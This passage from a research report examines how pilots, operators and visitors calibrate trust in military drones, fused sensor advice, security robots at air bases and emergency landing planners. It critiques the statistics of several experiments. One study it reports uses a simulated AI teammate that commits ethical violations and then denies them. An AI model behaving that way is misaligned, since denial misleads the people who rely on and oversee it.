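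A result like this from 13 people can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. Suppose the change in a pilot's trust in the working drones, from missions without a fault to missions with one, varies between pilots with a standard deviation of one point on a seven-point scale. A simple paired test on 13 pilots would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average drop of 0.85 points, but only about a 38 per cent chance of detecting a drop of half a point. Even if the average change were zero, the data would still be compatible with a true drop of up to 0.6 points. Collecting 24 observations from each pilot makes each pilot's average more precise, but it cannot show how much other pilots would differ. Lyons told Dolan that this was "just one study, with a pretty small sample size", and called for replication.

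The result is also limited because the error was mild. A pilot who sees a drone fall behind and catch up has little reason to doubt the other three, but she might react very differently if a drone attacked a friendly aircraft. The pilots also had an advantage over many of Shaw's students, because somebody told them about any error they had missed. The study therefore tested whether distrust spreads from a known fault, but finding the fault may be the harder task in combat.

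Dolan attributes the result to the pilots' expertise, which is plausible, but no novices flew the same missions for comparison. Shaw's students also distinguished between drones better when they had information about each one's accuracy. So information may explain the result, rather than the pilots' thousands of hours in fighters. Giving students the pilots' missions, with the same air battle manager, would help settle this.

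Lyons's team also tested whether pilots would find it easier to judge the drones separately if they seemed to be of different types. In some missions all four had the same name, either SNAKE or LION, while in others there were two of each, with suggested differences in capability. Mixing the types had no significant effect on the pilots' trust. Lyons was surprised, but thought the missions may have given pilots too little reason to care about the types. One drone's failure also lowered trust in the others only slightly, so there was little loss of trust for the different names to reduce.

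The faulty drone did significantly increase the pilots' mental workload, so this small sample was large enough to reveal some effects. Pilots who trusted a drone more also tended to report a lower workload. A fault can both lower trust and create more work, so the two would be linked even if neither affected the other, and the link doesn't show that raising trust would reduce workload.

### First impressions of one adviser

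In the AFRL study, pilots had to judge four aircraft separately. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust when Controlling Collaborative Combat*, studied what happens when a pilot receives a single recommendation based on the sensors of all four aircraft. Both work for CAE USA, the training and simulation company that funded the research. Their 28 participants were 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience.

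The participants sat in a high-fidelity F-16 simulator and directed four CCAs from a tablet. Their task was to find and destroy enemy air defences. In each of four missions, lasting up to 15 minutes, they had to classify five radar emitters as real targets or decoys:

1. The software combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score from 0 to 100 per cent.
2. Under the rules of engagement, a score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack.
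3. The participant could follow the score or first open each drone's own sensor data to check it.
4. After each decision, a report told the participant whether it had been right.

The participants also used the CONS prompt to rate their trust from 1 to 5 during the mission. The prompt now blinked after 45 seconds. Scielzo and Lin gave more weight to ratings made soon after one of the reports.

The researchers had programmed some of the confidence scores to be misleading. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.82 in missions where the scores were accurate throughout or at first, and 2.37 in missions where they were misleading throughout or at first. The difference of nearly one and a half points is much larger than the third of a point in the earlier search-and-rescue experiment. The reports probably help explain the larger difference, because participants learned from them straight away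 when the advice had been wrong.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy at the start of a mission anchored trust, and that later changes in accuracy had no significant effect on it. The two averages above do not establish this. The table below compares two ways a hypothetical participant might behave if she gives a 4 when the scores are accurate and a 2 when they are misleading.

| Mission | Scores for the five emitters | Average trust if she updates at once | Average trust if the first three fix her opinion |
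|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three misleading, then two accurate | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | All accurate | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | Three accurate, then two misleading | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | All misleading | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Someone who updated immediately would average 3.6 over missions 2 and 3 and 2.4 over missions 1 and 4. The actual averages are quite close to these, so the gap between the two pairs of missions does not prove anchoring.

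The comparisons between single missions are better evidence of anchoring. Trust in mission 1 differed significantly from trust in mission 3, but not from trust in mission 4. If people updated their trust immediately, trust in mission 1 should have been closer to trust in mission 3 than to trust in mission 4. As anchoring predicts, trust also did not differ significantly between missions 2 and 3, even though two of the five scores in mission 3 were misleading.

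The first three emitters were also the majority, so anchoring is not the only possible explanation. Participants who noticed only that most of the scores were right, or that most were wrong, would produce the same pattern without giving the early scores extra weight. Participants who ran out of time might also have missed the last emitters. To separate these explanations, researchers could use six emitters, make three scores accurate and three misleading, and vary only the order. They could also report how ratings changed after the switch. The earlier search-and-rescue experiment gives some support to anchoring, because people who began with poor advice later rejected more of the good advice.

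The paper's design table and results section also give different schedules for the missions. The table lists mission 3 as misleading throughout and mission 4 as two accurate scores followed by three misleading ones. This report uses the schedule in the results section, which is more plausible because the table's schedule would mean that participants gave high ratings to advice that was always wrong.

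### Did trust improve performance?

According to the paper's discussion section, both CONS and Schaefer's trust questionnaire were related to performance. But the results section reports no significant relationship between CONS and performance, only correlations in the expected direction. A shortened form of the questionnaire did correlate with how accurately participants classified emitters (0.41) and how often they followed the recommendations (0.48).

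Those two correlations are not good evidence that trust improves performance. Participants classified emitters more accurately when the advice was good, and they also trusted good advice more, so trust and accuracy would rise together even if trust had no effect. They also filled in the questionnaire after the reports had shown them how well they had done, so their success may have raised their trust.

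The analysis also seems to treat several results from the same person as independent, as the first trial of CONS did. The same 28 people flew all four missions, so a standard repeated-measures test would have 81 degrees of freedom for error. Scielzo and Lin report 84 for their comparison of trust across missions, which is the number for 88 independent results.

The main result probably holds despite this, because the difference between conditions was large, and ignoring that the same people experienced both conditions usually makes a difference harder to detect. The correlations with performance are more doubtful. They pool 71 to 81 missions from at most 28 people, so they look more certain than they are.

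The experiment compared CONS ratings with the shortened questionnaire, a check that was missing from the first trial of CONS. The two correlated at 0.59, so they share about a third of their variation. They seem to measure related things, but a researcher could not substitute one for the other.

A wrist sensor was less useful. The simulator's metal shell interfered with its wireless signal, leaving only the pilots' heart-rate data. Scielzo and Lin found that heart rates in the 30 seconds before and after a report differed from those at other times by a statistically significant amount, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The difference could equally reflect the excitement of hearing whether an attack had succeeded.

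### Telling drones apart and noticing change

The two simulator studies suggest that pilots can tell a faulty drone from a sound one, but that people may be slow to revise their first impression of a single adviser. Lee and See's concept of specificity covers both matching trust to a particular machine, which the AFRL pilots did, and adjusting it over time, which Scielzo and Lin's participants did less successfully.

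The comparison is tentative because Scielzo and Lin do not report separate trust ratings for the pilots during the missions. The pilots, who made up half the sample, may have revised their opinions faster than the other participants. They did score higher on a questionnaire about general readiness to trust technology, 3.96 against 3.58 out of 5. But they were also 17 years older on average, so it is impossible to know whether flying experience or age explains the difference.

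The tasks also gave people different kinds of evidence. A drone that falls behind is easy to notice when three others are holding their positions, but participants had nothing to compare a confidence score with unless they opened the separate sensor readings.

It may be reasonable to lose trust slowly over five emitters. After three accurate scores and one misleading one, the software has still been right 75 per cent of the time, and a participant who doesn't know that the experimenters have changed its accuracy could dismiss the error as bad luck. In combat, though, an enemy may start jamming a drone's sensors halfway through a mission, which would make its earlier successes a poor guide to its current reliability. If anchoring applies to CCAs, pilots will be better at catching a drone that performs badly from the start than one that begins to fail after working well for an hour.

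Combining the drones' data can also prevent the pilot from using component-specific trust. For example, software might simply average four drones' confidence that an emitter is a real target. If three report 90 per cent but the fourth has a faulty sensor and reports 30, the average is 75 per cent. That is below the threshold of 80, so the software does not recommend an attack even though the target is real. Good fusion software would weight the sensors better than this. But if it fails, a pilot who sees only the final score cannot tell which drone is at fault, and may reasonably distrust the advice from all four.

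### How many drones can one pilot watch?

A pilot can learn that a drone has become less reliable only if she or somebody else is watching it. Every extra drone leaves her less time for each of the others, so workload limits how well she can match her trust in each drone to its reliability.

Suppose a pilot can spare 15 seconds of every half minute from flying her own aircraft, and each healthy drone needs five of those seconds. She can supervise three drones. If one develops a fault and needs 15 seconds by itself, the three together need 25, and she has to neglect either her own flying or the two drones that seem to be working. A ratio of drones to pilots that suits a fault-free mission may therefore be too high once something goes wrong.

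Larger teams also have faults more often. If each drone has a 5 per cent chance of developing a fault during a mission, and the faults are independent, the chance of at least one fault is about 14 per cent with three drones and 34 per cent with eight. The past proposals that Trevithick lists range from three to eight drones per crewed fighter.

Earlier experiments support the low end of that range. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which operators performed better with two vehicles in a target-tracking task but had difficulty with three or more. In another study it cites, one operator controlled four vehicles in a benign setting, and the workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, particularly when the operator had to communicate. Those drones had less capable software than a CCA does, so the limit for Air Force pilots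 could be higher. But the operators were not also flying a fighter, which would have made the task harder.

The obvious remedy is to let the drones do more by themselves. Rebensky and colleagues, who included an AFRL researcher, tested this with four simulated drones searching for soldiers along possible convoy routes. They analysed data from 41 adults, averaging 24 years old, more than half of whom had never used a drone. Each person flew four five-minute missions at different levels of autonomy:

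- In the manual condition, the drones found potential targets, and the person labelled each as friendly, enemy or neutral.
- In the advice condition, a drone suggested a label, but the person still had to select one.
- In the consent condition, the drone selected the label and the person confirmed or changed it.
- In the veto condition, the drone labelled the target and closed the case, and the person could reopen it.

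The drones found and labelled targets correctly about 92 per cent of the time. In the consent and veto conditions, people labelled more targets correctly and reported lower stress and workload than in the manual and advice conditions. Advice alone did not significantly reduce stress or workload, perhaps because people had to consider the drone's advice and still label the targets themselves.

People also corrected fewer of the drones' mistakes as autonomy increased. Each mission with automated labels contained two wrong ones, and people left the most uncorrected in the veto condition, where they also found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed. This didn't show in overall accuracy because the drones were usually right. Someone who did nothing in the veto condition would have had 22 of the 24 labels correct. That may be good enough for a map, but the two wrong labels would matter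 far more if the drones were choosing what to attack.

People's stated trust did not change significantly with the level of autonomy, so it could not be used to detect that they were correcting fewer mistakes. Rebensky and colleagues had also excluded six people whose trust ratings or number of manual photographs, which the researchers treated as a sign of distrust, were unusually far from the average. Excluding outliers is common, but in a study of trust it may remove the people whose overtrust or undertrust matters most.

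The consent condition looks like the best compromise in this experiment, and Rebensky and colleagues cite earlier research by Ruff and others that also supported asking the operator for consent. It may not remain the best with more drones or a faster fight. If each drone requests one decision a minute, four drones interrupt the pilot every 15 seconds and eight interrupt her every 7.5 seconds. At some point she will start confirming requests without reading them, and consent will then offer no more protection than a veto. The Army's study of 17 aviators gives some reason to expect this, because they accepted more prompts from automation when their workload was high.

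Heavy workload could also bring back the pull-down effect. Judging each drone separately takes more attention than forming one opinion of the group, and watching the drones was a main task for the AFRL pilots. A pilot who is also evading a missile may apply one rule to all the drones, such as ignoring them after one bad report or approving every request. Repeating the AFRL study with eight drones and an enemy attack would test this.

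In December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey warned about drowning pilots in data, which suggests that the Air Force has not yet solved the problem. Trevithick reports that Cropsey, speaking of military operators in general, said a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming them in real time. Cropsey wants pilots' decisions to be faster as well as simpler. Faster decisions may conflict with well-calibrated trust, because pilots need time to check a drone they doubt. Cropsey does not want speed for its own sake, and he wants the trial and error to happen in simulators before anyone's life is at risk.

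AFRL is studying how pilots manage several uncrewed fighters from the cockpit, especially when they order the drones to attack (Myers, 2025, in *Fights On*). This conflict is likely to be sharpest at those moments. The results could show that no single ratio of drones to pilots is correct. One pilot might comfortably supervise six drones on patrol but only two that are about to fire.

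## What is known about trust in ground robots that guard air bases?

Unlike a pilot who has trained to direct a drone and can call it off, a visitor who meets a security robot at the gate of an air base may never have seen one and cannot overrule it. AFRL studied such meetings from the outsider's point of view in its main experiments on security robots. It found that people's trust depends on how reliable the robot is, and sometimes on what they hear about its purpose.

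The field evidence is much thinner for ground robots than for aircraft. AFRL spent three years surveying and interviewing F-16 pilots about Auto-GCAS, whereas most of the public information about patrol robots comes from announcements and demonstrations.

### What the robots do by themselves

Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida received its first four-legged patrol robots, Vision 60s made by Ghost Robotics, in March 2021. Del Valle writes in *Tyndall brings in the big dogs* that they serve as mobile sensors that can cover remote parts of the base while human guards continue their own patrols. Task & Purpose reports that each robot walks a set path while a sergeant responsible for the base's electronic sensors watches. In 2020 the U.S. Air Force said that staff in the base's operations centre would also be able to drive the robots with a virtual-reality headset and speak to people through an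 attached radio.

The robots are therefore semi-autonomous in the narrow sense that software controls their walking, but a person decides what to do about an intruder. In March 2024, the company Asylon demonstrated a robotic dog, which was also remotely operated, to security forces at MacDill Air Force Base, also in Florida. Support Our Troops (2024), a charity, describes such robots as essentially "a camera on legs" and says they cost up to half a million dollars each.

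A guard using one of these robots has to trust its camera, its data link and its ability to stay on its path. A pilot has to trust a Fury with much more, but a guard can still overtrust a robot that never malfunctions by thinking of a fence as covered when the robot only passes it periodically. If a robot passes a stretch of fence every 30 minutes, and an intruder arrives at a random time and needs five minutes to cross, the robot has a one in six chance of passing during the crossing. This assumes the robot sees only the stretch it is passing. An intruder who has watched the robot follow the same path for a week can avoid it altogether.

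The Air Force also wants machines to find and clear unexploded bombs from runways after an attack. Overtrust here would mainly endanger people other than the operator, such as aircrew who later taxi over the runway and may know only that somebody has declared it clear. Even a vehicle that finds 95 per cent of bombs would, on average, leave two behind on a runway with 40.

### Directing a dozen vehicles by calling plays

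Robots save a base little work if a sergeant has to watch each one closely. AFRL led an effort across several services to let one person direct many vehicles, which produced a prototype control station called IMPACT. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes the station, which combines software that allocates vehicles, plans their routes and recommends courses of action. The operator used it to defend a simulated base with air, ground and surface vehicles.

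The operator can direct them by calling "plays". A play is a single high-level command that sets out what one or more vehicles should do, much as a sports team's captain calls a move that the players have already learned. If a sensor on the fence raised an alarm, for example, a response might go like this:

1. The operator calls a play to inspect that point on the fence.
2. The software compares the available vehicles. A drone may arrive sooner, but a ground robot may be able to stay longer.
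3. It plans a route for each vehicle it has chosen and recommends a course of action.
4. The operator accepts the plan or changes it.

IMPACT also allows closer control of individual vehicles, so operators do not have to use plays for everything.

With plays, the operator has to trust the planner as well as the vehicles. A ground robot may reach the fence too late because the planner was wrong to send it, even if the robot performed perfectly. An operator who blames the robot will then distrust it unfairly and keep relying on a faulty planner. Pilots have a similar problem with fused sensor data. Other experiments with mixed teams of vehicles have tested how much a planner should explain its choices.

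Draper and colleagues report that IMPACT helped its operator effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles. AFRL's cockpit study had only four drones, but its operator also had a fighter to fly. Simulation may leave out much of what goes wrong on the ground, such as a robot getting stuck in mud.

More importantly, the number of vehicles measures how much an operator can handle, not whether the operator's trust in IMPACT matches its reliability. An operator who accepted every recommendation without reading it could manage a dozen vehicles well as long as the planner was right. To test whether trust was appropriate, researchers would have to include some bad plans and count how many the operators rejected.

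In November 2021, at the last field experiment of DARPA's OFFSET programme on swarms, one user controlled 174 small vehicles, 90 of them on the ground, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). An operator who divided her attention equally among them would have about 20 seconds an hour for each. She could not learn any one robot's track record in that time, so she would have to trust the swarm and its tactics as a whole. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied a swarm commander in the same programme's exercises at US Army urban training sites. They note a general concern that such a job could give one person more work than they can handle.

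The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has since brought a similar idea to working air bases. *Project BOAR* (2024) describes a central station meant to control vehicles on land, in the air, at sea and under water, though its first events used small drones. At the 2023 Air Force Marathon, the team inspected a roof and an aircraft, sent information to the event's command centre and handled four real requests, including one to identify an unknown drone flying along the route. There were no incidents, which is encouraging, but one event is weak evidence of reliability. If ground robots join the system, researchers could study operators who have real work to do and a real base to protect.

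### A robot that uses force at a checkpoint

The robot in AFRL's security experiments had more authority than the ones at Tyndall. For *Trusting Robocop* (2019), Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants' average age was 37, and 63 per cent were men. They watched a two-minute video of a real robot guarding a checkpoint, with actors playing the visitors.

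Three men approach the robot in turn. It checks the first two men's badges and lets them through. It refuses the third and tells him to go to the main security facility, but he looks confused and comes closer. The robot gives a final warning. When he tries to scan his badge again, the robot signals that force is authorised and shines a high-intensity strobe light at him until he covers his eyes and moves away. The researchers had told viewers that the light was a kind of laser dazzler, a non-lethal device that troops use to keep people out of secure areas.

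The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault. This is realistic, since a guard watching such a scene on a screen may not know either. But because the video did not reveal whether the robot's most important decision was correct, viewers could not calibrate their trust in it. Their answers therefore measure their attitudes to the robot but not whether those attitudes were justified.

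Viewers rated the robot's ability, integrity and benevolence on seven-point scales. Gallimore and colleagues call these ratings "trustworthiness", but the ratings record viewers' opinions rather than the robot's actual reliability. Combining the men's and women's averages gives about 4.5 for ability, 4.1 for integrity and 2.8 for benevolence. Viewers thought the robot was fairly competent but did not think it cared much about anyone's welfare.

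The researchers measured trust with ten statements such as "I would rely on the robot without hesitation." Women averaged 3.89 and men 3.39, a statistically significant but small difference. A randomly chosen woman from the sample would score higher than a randomly chosen man about 60 per cent of the time. The video may partly explain the difference, as all the visitors in it were men, and male viewers may have found it easier to imagine themselves in the strobe light.

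Viewers also rated how much they would like to see such a robot used in various places, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Place | Average support for using the robot |
|---|---|
| Military installation | 3.46 |
| Forward operating base | 3.24 |
| Government building | 3.06 |
| Police station | 2.89 |
| High-crime neighbourhood | 2.74 |
| College campus | 2.57 |
| Hospital | 2.40 |
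| Low-crime neighbourhood | 2.19 |
| Home | 2.00 |

People clearly preferred military use of the robot to public use, and later experiments found the same. But support for using it at a military installation was less than half a point above neutral. People may find it easier to accept an armed robot in a place they never expect to go, so the airmen, families and contractors who pass through a base's gates every day might answer differently.

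### What people hear about the robot's purpose

Lee and See list a machine's purpose among the sources of trust. Lyons and his colleagues tested the effect of purpose in *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021). They used a similar video and divided 320 people among eight conditions, which combined two levels of reliability with four statements of what they called the robot's social intent. Reliability affected both trust and perceived trustworthiness. The paper reports that stated intent affected perceived trustworthiness, but does not report an effect on trust itself.

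These two results are compatible, because a viewer may believe that a robot's designers meant well and still not want to be at its mercy. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. If the groups were equal in size, 80 people heard each statement. A simple comparison of two such groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

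*The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022), a later online experiment with 340 people, did find that trust was higher when the researchers described the robot's intent as benevolent rather than self-protective. They also varied how much authority the robot had to make decisions, and concluded that intent may matter most when the robot has discretion over how to act on it. This makes sense because a robot that must follow a fixed rule will do the same thing whatever its stated purpose.

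However, a statement of purpose can raise trust without making the robot any better. If two bases installed the same robot but only one told visitors that it was there to protect them, visitors to that base might trust the robot more, even though it wrongly refused just as many people at both. The 2021 paper suggests that information about a robot's intent-based programming could increase public acceptance of its use of force. Greater acceptance would be justified if the information described something the software really does, such as always giving two warnings before using the light, but a reassuring slogan would only encourage overtrust.

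Trust in the robot also varies with people's personalities and their attitudes toward automation. In *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020) showed 316 people a two-minute video of the same kind. Trust varied with how agreeable people were, how strongly they expected automation to be nearly perfect, and how strongly they believed that a single error means a system is flawed.

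People's existing attitudes to robots may matter more when a robot judges intentions than when it checks badges. *Trust in the Danger Zone* examined trust in a robot that assesses threats during security operations. Participants adjusted their trust appropriately to the robot's behaviour and to signs of danger, while explanations of the robot's assessments had only minor effects. But when the robot analysed people's motives and intentions as a human might, several of the participants' existing attitudes to robots predicted how much they trusted it. The paper suggests using trust questionnaires to help select personnel, and personalising their training, which an air base could do for its guards but not for its visitors.

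### The guard, the visitor and the viewer

Cockpit studies usually measure the trust of the person who relies on the machine. At a checkpoint, the guard relies on the robot, but the robot may harm the visitor. Most participants in the checkpoint experiments had neither role. They were civilians who watched a video and faced no consequences if the robot was wrong. This suited Gallimore and colleagues, who wanted the opinions of people outside the encounter. They acknowledge that the results might have been different if participants had dealt with the robot themselves, and that they did not check whether viewers believed it could hurt anyone.

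Reliability means something different to a visitor than to a guard. Suppose a robot checks 1,000 people a day, one of whom has no right to enter. It always catches that person, but it also refuses one valid badge in every 100. It is right about 99 per cent of the time, which may satisfy the guard. But about ten of the 11 people it refuses each day are entitled to enter. If the robot uses force on anyone who stays to argue, most of the people at risk will be legitimate visitors, who may also be more likely than intruders to try again.

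A guard who sees only the 99 per cent figure could easily overtrust the robot's refusals. Only the guard can correct a mistaken refusal, because the visitor cannot override the robot. Whether guards step in before the robot uses force therefore matters most, and viewers' ratings cannot predict it.

Stars and Stripes reported that AFRL planned in 2020 to show troops videos of autonomous machines behaving unexpectedly. Lyons wanted to know how a machine should explain afterwards what it had done and why. Testing troops would bring the research closer to the people who will operate these robots, but watching a video would not put them in danger. Guards can train with a robot for weeks, but a visitor such as a delivery driver who comes to the base once a year may have only the robot's spoken instructions to go on.

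## Can design, training and experience bring trust into line with reliability?

People who direct these machines for a living have more chances to learn their limits than a driver who meets a security robot once a year. Designers can build displays that explain a machine's advice, instructors can demonstrate its weaknesses, and operators can watch it work. Explanations have raised operators' trust in several experiments, but there is less evidence that they help people tell good advice from bad. Learning from experience is slow, because a pilot would have to watch a good drone perform hundreds of tasks to find out how reliable it is.

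### What a machine can show its operator

Transparency is how far a machine shows the operator what it is doing, why, and how sure it is. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, describe a model of it that Jessie Chen and others published at the Army Research Laboratory in 2014. The model has three levels. If a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) turned away from its patrol, for example, the pilot's display might give her:

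- what the drone is doing (turning east)
- why (its sensors have detected a radar ahead, and its orders are to stay out of range)
- what it expects, and with what uncertainty (back on patrol in four minutes, with a 70 per cent chance of avoiding detection).

Sadler and colleagues point out that when time is short, a pilot may decide well enough knowing only the drone's proposed action and its likely result, and that reading the reasons could delay her too long.

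The uncertainty estimate is the part most directly related to calibration, because it can give the operator a reason to trust the machine less. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports that in two experiments with displays based on Chen's model, trust rose with transparency only up to a point, and adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Average trust might not change even if the display worked, because people could trust the machine more when its estimated uncertainty was low and less when it was high.

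### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

An explanation could make people better at telling good advice from bad, or it could just make them agree more often. Researchers can find out which only if some of the advice in their experiment is bad.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people play the operator of a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent gave them two plans, a top recommendation and a second choice. They ran eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not.

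Greater agreement alone would have improved performance only slightly. Suppose the second plan was right whenever the first was wrong, and an operator accepted the first plan 60 per cent of the time regardless of its quality. She would choose correctly in 52.5 per cent of missions. Accepting it 80 per cent of the time, still indiscriminately, would raise that by only five points, to 57.5 per cent. A clear improvement therefore probably means that people were also getting better at spotting the bad plans.

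The evidence from pilots is less encouraging. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014), conducted for AFRL, tested a NASA planner that recommends where to land in an emergency. Pilots' trust in the planner mattered because, in an earlier simulation, many had preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better weather and winds, and those who chose badly for this reason tended to crash.

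Twelve airline pilots worked through six diversions in the Denver area, presented on slides. At the lowest level of transparency, they saw the options in random order, with the weather, runway and airport facilities for each. At the next level, they also saw the planner's estimate of the chance of landing on the first attempt. At the highest level, they also saw the reasons, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing. In half the diversions, the pilots had important information that the planner lacked, such as a passenger's serious illness.

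The pilots ranked the options, and the researchers compared each ranking with the planner's. A correlation of 1 means the two orders were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| What the pilot saw | Agreement when the planner had the relevant facts | Agreement when it lacked an important fact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Options and estimated chance of landing | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
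| Options, estimate and reasons | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The difference in the last column doubled when pilots saw the planner's estimate, then fell almost back to its starting point when they also saw the reasons. If explanations helped pilots tell good advice from bad, it should have kept growing. Adding the reasons did not increase agreement with good advice but seems to have increased agreement with bad advice. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have been too convincing and caused overtrust.

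They also compared each pilot's ranking with the typical ranking across all the pilots, and the result supports the same conclusion. When the planner lacked an important fact, the correlation was 0.72 when pilots saw only the options and 0.48 when they saw the full explanation, so pilots who read the reasons moved away from their colleagues' judgement and towards the planner's.

None of these changes is statistically significant, and each figure in the table comes from only about a dozen rankings, so the changes could be due to chance. The different scenarios may also explain some of them. The data don't fully support the study's conclusion that sharing this kind of information helps operators place appropriate trust in automation. Trust was significantly higher with the full explanation than with the options alone, and all 12 pilots preferred having the reasons, but neither result shows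 that their trust was appropriate. The pilots were also about as confident in the planner's options when it lacked an important fact as when it had all the important facts.

The lowest level was also an odd baseline because it hid which option the planner preferred. Comparing it with the other two levels partly tests whether advice influences pilots at all, not only whether explaining the advice makes it more influential.

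The planner's reasons were true, but a safe runway can still be the wrong choice for a patient who needs a hospital. The pilots lacked a reminder of what the planner had left out, and some suggested letting the pilot enter the reason for the diversion. A CCA display could do something similar by listing the facts behind a recommendation. A pilot who knew of a friendly patrol in the area could then see that the software lacked that information.

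Sadler and colleagues then tested a later version of the planner in a more realistic simulation with another 12 airline pilots. This time each pilot sat at a ground station and had to divert six aircraft under time pressure, which is closer to directing several drones. Three of the six aircraft had a safe option, but for the other three even the best option had only a 40 to 65 per cent chance of a successful first landing.

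Trust again rose with transparency. Pilots opened the weather report or approach chart to check 62 to 65 per cent of the recommendations when they saw no estimate, and 28 to 44 per cent when they saw one. With the estimate, they looked for alternatives for about 38 per cent of the low-risk aircraft and 77 per cent of the high-risk ones, compared with about 74 per cent of each without it. The estimate evidently helped them spend their limited time on the aircraft in most danger.

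The number apparently changed what pilots did. Adding the reasons made no significant difference to how much they checked, and seems mainly to have changed how they felt about the planner.

This experiment could not show whether the pilots would have caught bad advice, because by the planner's own measure every recommendation was the best available. Checking less therefore did no harm. If some of the low-risk estimates had been wrong, and pilots had checked those as often as the rest, they would have left about two-thirds of the errors unchecked when the estimate was displayed and a little over a third when it was not. The paper's abstract reports that agreement also rose with transparency, but there was no significant effect in the statistical test.

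### Experiments on preventing overtrust

Telling people a machine's track record is simpler than explaining its reasoning. In Shaw's experiment, three drones were always right and the fourth was right only 70 per cent of the time. Telling students the drones' track records improved their calibration but barely improved their accuracy.

One reason may be that better-calibrated trust helps only if the operator can do better than the machine she has stopped trusting. Suppose a student could identify a vehicle correctly from its photograph 80 per cent of the time. Checking every label from the faulty drone would raise that drone's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, but her accuracy across all four drones would rise only from 92.5 to 95 per cent. A pilot who correctly distrusts a drone's target labels but has no sensor of her own is worse off, because she can only hold fire or send another drone.

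Shaw's project also tested whether people trust automation less when they have more to lose. Thirty participants received $50 each and defended a no-fly zone for seven minutes alongside an automated partner. Half could lose $10 if they performed badly, and the other half could lose $40. Those with more at stake intervened more often in the partner's half of the airspace. They let fewer enemies through but did not score significantly higher. Shaw interprets this as a sign that people may rely on automation too little when the stakes are high.

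The interventions may instead have been sensible under the scoring rules. A participant earned 30 points for destroying one of the more valuable enemies in the partner's area, but 50 if the partner destroyed it, and lost 30 if it got through. Leaving it to the partner therefore scored more on average only if the partner succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time, and the threshold was the same for less valuable enemies. Shaw does not report the partner's success rate. The result is still a reason for caution about laboratory studies in which participants lose nothing, because pilots in combat may step in more often than those studies suggest.

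In the last part of the project, researchers studied whether people work better with a machine they regard as a teammate. In one experiment with 60 people, describing the partner as a teammate rather than a tool raised trust in it but did not improve performance. The partner was equally reliable under either description, so the Air Force has good reason to be careful with the word "team".

In a second experiment, also with 60 people, some participants set goals and clarified roles with their partner before defending ships against missiles, while others played a cooperative version of *Tetris* with it. Those who set goals and roles reported more trust and scored higher. Shaw attributes the improvement to better social relations, but agreeing on who will do what could help people even if their feelings about the machine stayed the same. A squadron could easily include this step in a briefing.

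### Can a machine win trust back?

An operator who has lost trust in a machine may start to ignore it even when it is right, so designers have experimented with machines that apologise. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* reports two studies of how an AI's ethical failures affect trust. In the first, people read scenarios in which an AI teammate recommended actions that either followed or violated ethical principles. Violations affected both how ethical the AI seemed and how much people trusted it, but the type of violation affected only how ethical it seemed.

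In the second study, people worked on a team task with a simulated AI that committed ethical violations and then either apologised for them or denied them. In focus groups afterwards, participants said they trusted it less, though they would still trust it to perform tasks. Neither the apologies nor the denials restored the lost trust.

Focus groups are better at revealing people's reasons than at measuring the size of an effect, and members can influence one another, so these results don't show that apologies never work. But the participants' reaction seems reasonable. A person who apologises may feel shame and fear punishment, both of which make a repeat less likely. An apology from software is a line of text, and the code that caused the violation may be unchanged, in which case restoring trust would have produced overtrust.

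The participants also judged the AI's ethics separately from its competence, an example of what Lee and See call specificity. After a drone recommended an unlawful attack, a pilot might likewise keep using it to search for radars but refuse to consider its advice on targets.

F-16 pilots kept trusting Auto-GCAS despite its nuisance activations, partly because they understood the problem and knew that a fix was coming. This suggests that after a CCA fails, engineers would do better to explain the cause, correct it and give pilots the results of the new tests. Until then, pilots are probably right to trust the aircraft less.

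### What experience cannot teach

A pilot can learn from flying with a drone that it is bad, but not whether it is fairly good or very good. A drone that is right 80 per cent of the time has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8 to the power of ten) of completing ten tasks in a row without error, compared with about 60 per cent for a drone that is right 95 per cent of the time.

If a pilot began by thinking that her drone was equally likely to be 80 or 95 per cent reliable, ten tasks without an error should make her 85 per cent confident that it was the more reliable kind. If the two possibilities were 95 and 99 per cent, the same ten tasks should make her only 60 per cent confident.

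Testers can reverse the calculation to find how many tasks in a row a drone must complete before they can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that it meets a given standard. For 99 per cent reliability, the drone must complete 299, the smallest number *n* for which 0.99 to the power *n* is no more than 0.05.

| Reliability | Chance of ten tasks without an error | Error-free trials needed to show it with 95% confidence |
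|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 14 |
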